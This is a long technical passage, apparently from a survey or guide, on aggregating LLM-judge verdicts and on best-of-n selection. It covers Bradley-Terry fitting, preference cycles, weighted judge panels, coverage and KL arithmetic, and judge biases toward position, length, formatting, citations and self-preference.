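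The developer can fit the scores to the probabilities directly or first round each probability to a win or a loss. Rounding makes C's narrow win over B count as much as A's easy win over D. If rounding gives A a win in every match, raising A's score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. A small penalty for extreme scores solves this.

Rounding can still help when a judge's probabilities are erratic. Qian and colleagues had eight small open models judge 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, then compared the rankings with human scores. When Qwen2.5-7B judged coherence, the rank correlation was 0.51 with rounded verdicts and 0.45 with probabilities. When all eight judges were pooled, probabilities did better, with an average correlation of 0.49 over four criteria, compared with 0.47 for rounded verdicts. Pooling presumably cancelled some of the judges' errors.

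The plain mean win rate of the pooled judges reached only 0.45. The Bradley-Terry formula can't explain that gap, because the two methods must produce the same ranking when every pair is present. More likely, Qian and colleagues averaged over the two presentation orders before fitting the scores but apparently not before calculating the win rates.

### When the verdicts go round in a circle

Like people's preferences, a judge's verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

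Choosing each winner by a coin flip would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found cycles on about 4% of prompts when GPT-4-Turbo compared models of clearly different strength, and on about 8% when the models were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, hardly better than chance. Some newer judges also produce many cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

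Even a low rate of cycles can affect many prompts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four judges to compare the coherence of eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but because eight summaries contain 56 triples, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, nearly a third of a document's triples were cyclic. For best-of-n, a cycle among the top three candidates leaves the winner in doubt, though cycles among the weakest candidates don't matter.

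If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, one score per answer can't represent the cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. When each of those wins has probability 0.70, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if they were tied.

Whether more verdicts would help depends on what causes the cycles. Gupta and Kumar put them down to scattered noise, which repeated questions should reduce. Other evidence suggests that noise is only part of the cause:

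- Xu, Ruis and colleagues still found cycles with GPT-4-Turbo when all three verdicts stayed the same after swapping the answers. They suspect that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs.
- Pokharel and colleagues showed that under a simple Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, cycles should become rarer as the number of candidates grows. In their data on homeless households and emergency patients, the rate stayed roughly constant.
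- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies that no single ranking with independent random noise could explain, in every model and dataset tested. One of the datasets consists of moral dilemmas, so the result may not carry over fully to judging answers.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that, with GPT-4-Turbo, asking in both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random, but it slightly increased them with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A checklist of criteria helped a little. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but produced more cycles. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also describes a method intended to reduce cycles in the verdicts before they are combined.

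Another option is to reverse the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Gupta and Kumar tested this against human rankings of the eight summarisation systems. It matched the human rankings better than mean win rates did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for the other two. Each difference came from one pair of systems swapping places. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to find documents that need a human check.

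Pokharel and colleagues describe a check that needs no extra calls:

consistency = 1 − (cycles found / most cycles possible)

Four candidates can form at most two three-way cycles, so if A beat everyone while B, C and D formed a cycle, consistency would be 0.5. The shirt verdicts contain no cycles and score a perfect 1, even though they rank C second, so the check can't detect a judge that is consistently wrong.

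Consistency also differs from stability, which is how similar the rankings are when the developer repeats the process. Among the three small models Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama 3 8B was the most consistent on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the most stable rankings. More comparisons per candidate make a ranking more stable without making the judge more consistent. In simulations with consistency fixed at 0.5, Kendall's tau between repeated rankings was about 0.55 with 20 candidates and 0.79 with 100, because each candidate was compared with more others.

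Reward models can represent cycles if they give each answer a direction instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer is like a hand on a clock face and beats any answer less than half a turn behind it. Answers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock then form a cycle, because 4 beats 12, 8 beats 4 and 12 beats 8. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B with a reward based on three such clock faces. The trained model's answers beat a GPT-4-Turbo reference 56.5% of the time after a correction for length, compared with 41.9% when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model.

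GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge in that test, and the researchers changed both the training method and the reward model. With two older training methods, the new reward model did worse than Bradley-Terry on the same measure, so representing cycles doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

### Ties and repeated verdicts

Developers usually count a tie as half a win for each answer. Xu, Tan and colleagues did this in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) and found that leaving out ties hardly changed their rankings. A verdict of "neither" can also count as half a win each, but the developer should record it separately, because the ranking won't show that both answers failed.

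Under the definitions in *TrustJudge* (2025), a judge is inconsistent if it ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. Such verdicts can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. It is safer to read a tie as "too close to call" than as "equally good". Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that letting judges declare ties increased both position bias and cycles.

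If the judge writes out its reasoning, asking the same question again may produce a different verdict. Suppose it picks A over C in 60% of independent attempts. A majority of three verdicts favours A 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time. But voting strengthens whatever tendency the judge has. If it picks C over B in 55% of attempts, a majority of nine favours C 62% of the time.

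Taking the majority also hides the difference between a 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote, which the share of votes preserves. When the developer reads the token probabilities directly, repeating the same call adds little, and the extra calls are better used to judge the answers in swapped order or with another judge.

### Panels and weighted judges

A panel of different judges can cancel errors that one judge would repeat. The simplest method is to average their probabilities, but this gives a judge that is almost guessing the same influence as a good one. Both Qian and colleagues and Xu, Tan and colleagues add a weight for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

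P(judge prefers A to C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−weight × (score A − score C)))

The fitted shirt scores of A and C differ by 0.5. A judge with a weight of 2 would pick A 73% of the time, while a judge with a weight of 0.1 would pick it 51% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates the weights and the scores together, without human labels. Judges whose verdicts fit a common ranking get high weights, and those that choose almost at random get weights near 0.

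For the news summaries, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with human scores from 49.4 to 50.5, on a scale where 100 means identical order. The weights also closely matched the judges' internal consistency. But Gemma-2-9B, the best of the eight judges, reached 50.4 alone with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so the weighted panel was hardly better than its best member. Without human labels, though, a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge was best.

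Xu, Tan and colleagues ranked 20 chat models with ten judges. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. In another test, with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting raised the correlation with the weighted method's own full-data ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. This shows that the method needs less data, but not that it agrees better with people.

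Each judge on a panel can also score a different quality. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges score qualities such as truthfulness and conciseness, and trained a small network to combine the scores. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in the target ratings, compared with 49.8% for the plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the gain may not carry over to real people's ratings.

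Weighting by consistency doesn't remove a bias that most of the judges share. Qian and colleagues warn that if most of a panel consistently prefers longer answers, the combined ranking may also favor them. Xu, Tan and colleagues assume in their model that the judges err independently, which is doubtful for judges from the same family or with similar training. If every judge on the panel favors C for its warmth and none does the sum, C stays in second place.

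## How many candidates to draw and what selection gains

A ranking can only reorder the answers the policy has produced. If all four samples for the shirt question had given $68, no judge could have returned $66. Best-of-n therefore needs at least one good answer among the candidates, a condition researchers call coverage, and a judge that picks that answer.

### Where the candidates come from

The usual method is to sample every candidate from one policy with one prompt and rely on temperature for variety. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero the policy always takes the most likely token, so 16 samples would all be the same answer, called the greedy answer. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied but also worse on average. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave judges one greedy answer and nine answers sampled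 at temperature 1.0. Picking one of the ten at random gave worse results than always returning the greedy answer. It therefore makes sense to include the greedy answer among the candidates.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) also used temperature alone to vary the samples, but the researchers expected that changing the prompt would add more variety. AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, attached different tags to the prompt for different samples. For the shirt question, one prompt could ask for the working and another for a single sentence. Developers can also sample from several models, which may make different mistakes.

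Near-identical candidates cost as much to generate and judge as different ones, but they add almost nothing. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a policy gets half of its attempts right. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on every question, four attempts per question give 94% coverage. If the policy always gets half of the questions right and always gets the others wrong, coverage stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

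### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose the quality of the policy's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution, and a perfect judge picks the best. On average, the best of 4 answers is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above and the best of 64 is 2.34 above. Each fourfold increase in the number of answers adds less than the previous one. The gain also depends on how much the answers to the same prompt vary. If their standard deviation is 1 point on a ten-point scale, best-of-16 gains 1.77 points, but if the answers are nearly alike and it is 0.2 points, the gain is 0.35.

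Real judges are imperfect. If the judge's score and the true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, an answer that scores one standard deviation above the mean is, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The expected gains from choosing among 4, 16 and 64 candidates shrink by the same factor, to about 0.62, 1.06 and 1.41 standard deviations. Choosing among 64 candidates with this judge therefore gains about as much as choosing among 8 with a perfect one.

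This loss doesn't show up in win rates based on the judge's own scores. If we draw n + 1 answers and set one aside as the ordinary sample, each answer is equally likely to get the top score, so the best of the other n beats the ordinary sample n times out of n + 1. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is the highest possible win rate, since ties can only lower it. The win rate is much lower when quality decides the winner instead of the judge's score.

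| Candidates | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, correlation 0.6 | Win rate by the judge's scores | Win rate by quality, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 80% | about 68% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 94% | about 79% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 98% | about 86% |

The correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt. A judge can get a high correlation across a whole dataset by giving high scores to answers to easy prompts, where most answers are good, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared cheap judges with GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's overall but only 0.54 within prompts. Its choices captured 52% of the available gain, close to the 54% expected if scores are normally distributed.

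The calculation greatly overestimated the gain from weaker judges. GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but captured only 2% of the gain. In a 24-prompt pilot, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation was again 0.29, and the gain was 2.2%. GPT-4.1-mini gave tied scores 69.4% of the time, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for. Since GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores, these figures measure agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

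### Where more candidates start to hurt

The normal assumption is least reliable in the extreme tail, where the selected answer tends to fall when n is large. Even the 10,000th answer to the shirt question won't be much better than A, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. The judge's errors may also be different in the tail. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that causes the judge to give it the top score. Best-of-4 returns such an answer 0.4% of the time, best-of-64 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time. The correlation measured on ordinary answers would barely reflect this problem.

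*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on this damage. Let ε be the root mean square error of the scores on the policy's ordinary answers. Choosing among n candidates makes any particular answer at most n times as likely, so the average squared error rises at most n-fold. The root mean square error on selected answers is therefore at most √n × ε. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.05, the limit is 0.1 for 4 candidates, 0.2 for 16 and 0.4 for 64.

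The full bound also includes the benefit of drawing more candidates. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is:

shortfall from a good policy ≤ C/n + √n × ε

C is larger when good answers are rarer under the original policy. The first term falls as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because the judge has more chances to be wrong. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n does get worse in this way in some cases, so the rising term isn't just a weakness of the proof. The best n depends on C and ε, which developers seldom know for a given prompt.

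Their alternative picks at random among candidates whose scores clear a threshold, favoring those with higher scores. It computes the threshold from the scores themselves. They prove that its performance can't fall below a fixed level, no matter how many candidates the developer draws.

They compared the two methods on up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and scored the answers with reward models. On school mathematics, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant, even though they tuned the alternative and left best-of-n at its full 8,192 candidates. They think this is because best-of-n should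 be close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. They expect larger differences when quality comes in degrees, as it does for mathematical proofs.

### How far selection moves the answers

Users of best-of-n see a different distribution of answers from the policy's own. The KL divergence measures this shift. It averages, over the selected answers, the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For best-of-n, a formula that depends only on n puts a limit on it:

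KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Give every possible answer a percentile u by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere in this range, so its density is 1.
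2. The highest of n percentiles is below u only if all n are below u, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the selected answer is the slope of that curve, n × uⁿ⁻¹.
3. The ratio of the two densities is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. For the selected answers, ln u averages −1/n, which gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The first step assumes that answers vary continuously, so that no two samples are the same. Several earlier papers used the formula as an exact value, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a policy writes just two answers to a prompt, each half of the time. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. With four candidates, the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. For "What is the capital of France?", which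 a model nearly always answers the same way, the formula was already well above Beirami and colleagues' better estimates at about 20 candidates.

A small KL divergence suggests that selection has largely preserved the policy's other abilities, but it isn't evidence that the answers have improved, because the bound on the divergence is the same for a good judge and a bad one.

### Finding the good answer among the candidates

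Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that drawing more answers can raise coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, much more than it raises the accuracy of the selected answers. They drew up to 10,000 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 samples per problem and 98.4% with 10,000. They selected answers by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

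With thousands of attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Brown and colleagues checked this on easier school problems by reading the reasoning behind 105 correct answers, and found it sound in more than 90% of cases. A better judge could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested language model judges directly in JETTS, a benchmark with tasks in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Ten judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each chose among ten answers. The benchmark reports the share of the possible improvement that a judge achieves:

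helpfulness = (judge's result − greedy result) / (perfect selection − greedy result)

The best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, had a helpfulness score of 0.177, and the best reward model scored 0.113. If the greedy answer is correct on 60% of problems and the ten candidates include a correct one on 90%, a helpfulness of 0.177 raises accuracy to about 65%. Four of the ten judges had negative scores, so returning the greedy answer would have been better than using them. Judges helped most with following instructions and usually made results worse on programming.

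Standard tests of judges did little to predict this. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic was only about 4% less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness was 0.039. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. Candidates from one policy look much more alike. Comparing candidates in pairs usually worked better than rating them separately, which often produced ties near the top of the scale.

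Choosing the best of several answers is also harder than choosing the better of two. If a judge prefers a sound answer to each of five flawed ones 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it picks the sound answer from the six only 59% of the time. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports such a drop in accuracy when judges had to find a verified answer among four to seven flawed alternatives. The drop was largest when they had to compare long records of an AI agent's searches and reasoning.

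Revising an answer could in principle let the policy produce one that it never sampled. Zhou and colleagues tried this by giving the policy the judge's written criticism for up to nine rounds. No judge's criticism led to revisions that beat both the greedy answer and simple selection. The criticism was often about style, and some judges praised clear explanations that contained mistakes.

### Voting and automatic checks

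For questions with a short final answer, the developer can take the most common answer without asking a judge. Voting this way works when correct attempts agree and the mistakes are spread over different answers. Suppose the correct answer is $66, and the policy gives $66 on 40% of attempts, $68 on 35% and $88 on 25%. With more attempts, the vote becomes more likely to return $66. If $68 were the most common answer instead, more attempts would make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer. A judge can in principle pick a correct answer that appears only once, but only if it recognises the answer as correct.

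In JETTS, no judge reliably beat the vote on mathematics. On school problems, only two judges, both with 70 billion parameters, substantially improved on it, and only with relatively weak policies.

Two newer experiments also favour voting, but neither is conclusive. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) compared several selection methods on the same candidate answers to 198 multiple-choice science questions. Voting got 16.7% right, a judge based on Qwen3-32B got 6.6%, and a judge with 1.7 billion parameters got 5.6%. All three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the candidates were unusually poor, and voting's advantage may not hold with better ones. Qwen3-32B, which dates from 2025, is also far weaker than the best current models.

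*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) had a judge choose among four answers to each of 30 questions that required combining facts. The judge's choices were right on 3 questions, the first sample on 4 and the majority vote on 6. When the same judge could override an existing choice only if the change passed a fixed evidence check, the final choices were right on 8. Thirty questions are too few to establish the size of any of these differences, but restricting a judge in this way takes little extra work.

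Voting on the amount leaves A, B and D tied. It is sensible to vote first, then ask the judge to pick the best-written answer among those that agree with the winning amount. Poems and letters have no final answer to count, so the judge has to choose without a vote.

Extra samples are much more valuable where a program can check correctness. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt worked. Five attempts per bug fixed 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% and cost $39. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests both to choose a fix and to define success, but a developer facing a new bug may not have such tests.

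Tests can also give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a fix on one run and fail it on another. In a collection of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the collection listed as correct. False passes become a bigger problem as n grows, because there are more chances for a wrong program to pass.

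### Choosing n, and when to train instead

A developer can estimate the value of extra candidates before paying for them on every request. One way is to draw a large pool, perhaps 64 answers, for each of a few hundred typical prompts, and have people or a program mark the answers. Smaller values of n don't need new samples. If c of N answers are correct, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, include a correct one is:

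coverage with k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k from all N)

If 3 of 10 answers are correct, the chance that a random four include at least one correct answer (the coverage) is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The developer can then run the judge on random subsets of each size and compare its accuracy with coverage. If coverage rises with subset size but the judge's accuracy stays flat, money is better spent on the judge than on more samples. If coverage is flat, the developer needs different prompts or a better policy.

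When an automatic check exists, the system can keep sampling until an answer passes instead of drawing a fixed n. A policy that is right half the time then needs two attempts on average. Beirami and colleagues note that stopping at a threshold raises the score more than best-of-n does for the same compute, although it moves the distribution further for the same win rate.

Selecting on every request makes most sense when requests are few or mistakes have serious consequences. It also works with a commercial model that the developer can't retrain, and the developer can change the criteria quickly by editing the judge's prompt. But the developer pays for all the candidates and judge calls on every request, and even if these run in parallel, the user has to wait for the slowest answer and then for the judge.

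When traffic is heavy and the criteria are stable, training the policy to write the kind of answers the judge would select is usually cheaper than running selection on every request. If selection adds 2 cents per request and a training run costs $40,000, training costs less after 2 million requests. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n winners, for example. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) describe best-of-n as competitive but say it requires a lot of computation when it runs on every request. They instead sampled 64 answers per prompt in advance and used the best and worst as a preference pair for training a reward model.

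A developer can also train a policy on the judge's choices and then select among its answers, but the selection gains less than it would with the untrained policy. If scores are normally distributed and the judge is perfect, a policy trained to match best-of-16 exactly would average 1.77 standard deviations above the original mean. Taking the best of four candidates from it would be equivalent to best-of-64 from the original policy, which averages 2.34. The extra gain is 0.58 standard deviations (calculated before rounding), compared with 1.03 for taking the best of four from the untrained policy.

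## Systematic errors in the judge's choices

A judge's effect on selection or training depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. Suppose two judges compare thousands of pairs, each with one right answer and one wrong answer, and both pick the right answer 80% of the time. One judge errs at random, while the other errs only when the wrong answer is much warmer in tone than the right one.

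The random errors do little lasting damage. In 1,000 pairs the right answers win about 800 times, give or take 13. In 100,000 pairs they win about 80,000 times, give or take 126, so the share gets closer to 80%. Nothing in the text separates the wrong answers that won from the wrong answers that lost, so a reward model has no false rule to learn. It learns smaller gaps between the scores of right and wrong answers, but it still scores the right answers higher. The other judge's errors do follow a rule, and a reward model trained on more pairs learns that rule more precisely.

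A bias can enter the Bradley-Terry formula as an extra term:

P(judge picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality gap + length effect × length gap + position effect)))

A judge with position bias may pick a different answer when the two answers swap places, so comparing its verdicts in both orders can reveal this bias. The comparison can't reveal length bias, because the same answer is longer in both orders. Randomizing the order also keeps position from favouring any one kind of answer, so position bias acts like random error across a large dataset. It doesn't do this for biases based on length, tone or authorship, because those traits stay with the answer.

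Repeating the same question doesn't expose any of these biases. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, a model compared pairs of statements. It picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated 493 requests, but reversing the order of the statements changed the winner in about 9% of pairs.

### Position bias

After swapping the order of the answers, researchers either count the verdicts that changed or measure how far the judge leans towards one position. The two measures can give different results. In one replication in *JEV versus LLMs*, 8.8% of verdicts changed and the model leaned towards the second statement. In another, 8.5% changed but the model hardly leaned, because the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out.

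*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and 50%. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had predicted less than 5 points for three newer reasoning judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was under 5, at 3.8. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

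The direction of position bias varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order of the answers. It chose whichever answer came second in 794 of those cases and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer there, but it favoured the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used only 29 questions. The cause of position bias is unclear, though these differences suggest that the bias depends on the task and prompt as well as the model. Developers should therefore measure it on the prompts they will give the judge.

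Some changed verdicts are just indecision. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, give a way to recognise the rest. Suppose a judge ignores position and picks the answer it likes better with probability p, independently each time. The chance that its two verdicts contradict each other is:

2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%

Now suppose the judge ignores content and picks the first position with probability q. Its verdicts contradict each other whenever it picks the same position twice, with probability:

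q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 50%

Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four open model families. Gemma 2 contradicted itself on 78.8% of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Indecision alone can't explain the Gemma figure. If position were the only influence, Gemma would have picked the first answer about 88% of the time. Either indecision or position could explain the Llama and Qwen figures.

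If the developer runs each comparison with the answers in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as ties, a judge like Gemma would give no preference on nearly four pairs in five. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to avoid the second call by predicting from the judge's internal activations which verdicts would change if the order were swapped. Even if that works well, developers could use it only with models whose internals they can read.

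A judge that scores one answer at a time can still have a position bias, because the order of the rubric can affect its scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed rubric order with a balanced mix of orders and found that the top-ranked answer differed in 21% to 38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested. Shuffling the rubric at random requires no extra calls and improves the average correlation with human ratings, but a single shuffled call can still give the wrong winner for a particular prompt.

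### Length bias

Longer answers often contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work by Hu and colleagues, who argue that this is the main reason longer answers win. A judge that prefers the longer answer may therefore be correct, so a correlation between length and winning doesn't establish a bias.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses edited answers to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. One test compares an answer with a longer version that adds no substance, so a judge that chooses on quality should call a tie or slightly favour the original. The other compares an answer with a version that has been cut short, so the longer one is more complete. Three judges favoured the padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, and chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88%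 of the time. A Claude judge slightly favoured the unpadded answers (−0.12) and still chose the complete answer 96% of the time, so a judge can recognise completeness without rewarding padding.

Whether padding helps an answer also depends on the kind of padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that judges penalised obvious filler. But when the researchers added a clause that sounded authoritative and contained no information, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version every time.

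Length still has a large effect on how current models rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from clinicians. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, but in an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues cite, long clinical answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

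A judge can also favour length less than people do, since people prefer longer answers in some settings. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four open judges on two collections of scientific answers. In the larger one, SciArena, people showed no clear preference for longer answers, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured them. In the smaller one, ResearchQA, a typical difference in length (one standard deviation) raised the longer answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points when people judged, but by only 5.9 to 11.2 points when Llama, Gemma or Qwen did.

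Telling the judge to ignore length seems to do little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Dubois and colleagues instead corrected the results of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard of chat models. They fitted a regression that includes the difference in length, then calculated the win rate with that term removed. This brought the leaderboard closer to a ranking based on human votes. Developers can also drop pairs with large differences in length, much as the Allen Institute for AI filtered data for Olmo 3.

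Both remedies can remove real quality along with the bias, because thorough answers tend to be longer. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, length and quality were unrelated by design, but correcting for added elaboration still lowered a Claude Haiku judge's success at finding the best items from 0.93 to 0.87. That judge had hardly any of this bias to begin with.

### Style and confidence against accuracy

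A developer can test whether a warm tone sways the judge by writing a right and a wrong solution, each in a warm and a plain style, and having the judge compare the four versions. If the judge prefers the plain right solution to the plain wrong one, but prefers the warm wrong solution to the plain right one, it is giving tone more weight than accuracy.

Few experiments isolate a confident tone in this way. The test in which an authoritative clause made GPT-4o-mini favor an answer comes close, but it never compared that answer with a correct one. GPT-4o-mini also always chose answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain versions of the same content. In RubricBench, described earlier, the worse answer had such features, and ordinary judges picked the better answer less than half the time.

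High accuracy can hide this problem if the more impressive answer is usually also the right one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers about images. They tended to prefer the answer that looked more informative, even when it contradicted the image. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on the original benchmark, where the more informative-looking answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

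Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs where the better answer also looks better and on 35% of the others. Its accuracy is 66% when appearances mislead in 32% of pairs and 57.5% when they mislead in half. A simple measure avoids this dependence on the mix:

bias = accuracy when the better answer looks better − accuracy when it looks worse

This judge has a bias of 45 points on any mix. The same subtraction measures length bias, with "is longer" in place of "looks better".

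A reference answer or a pass-or-fail accuracy check can stop C. For open questions, the developer may have to pay for a separate fact check. Removing formatting before the comparison would also penalise answers that the formatting makes easier to read.

### The pull of citations

A citation can make an answer look reliable even when the source doesn't support it. Hou and colleagues studied 12,249 human comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA. The human raters could open the cited sources, but the judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B) saw only the text of the answers.

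The researchers used a regression to separate the number of citations from their diversity, after allowing for length and differences in content. They measured diversity with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that point to source i. Four citations to one source give a diversity of 0, and four citations to four different sources give 2.

On SciArena, both people and the judges preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources, but the effect was about three to four times as large for the judges. One standard deviation more source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. More citations in total lowered that chance by 3.5 points with people and 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, but had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen.

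The numbered citations in ResearchQA answers sometimes didn't match the reference list. People penalised these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation. The judges showed no comparable penalty, although they could have found them without opening a source.

These are correlations from only 169 comparisons, but Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists directly. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Pairing the titles with the wrong web addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. A wrong past year had a larger effect on all four judges than a year in the future, even though a future publication year is impossible. The reference lists affected the judges' choices, but it isn't clear that the judges checked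 whether the references were valid.

Hou and colleagues suggest giving judges rubrics for good citation practice and tools to read the cited documents. Reading the sources addresses the cause directly, but it adds retrieval and much more text to every comparison. A program that needs less compute could at least match inline citations to the reference list.

### Self-preference

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. *Manipulating Self Preference in LLMs* summarises this line of work as finding that judges that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. This suggested that judges favour an answer because it is their own.

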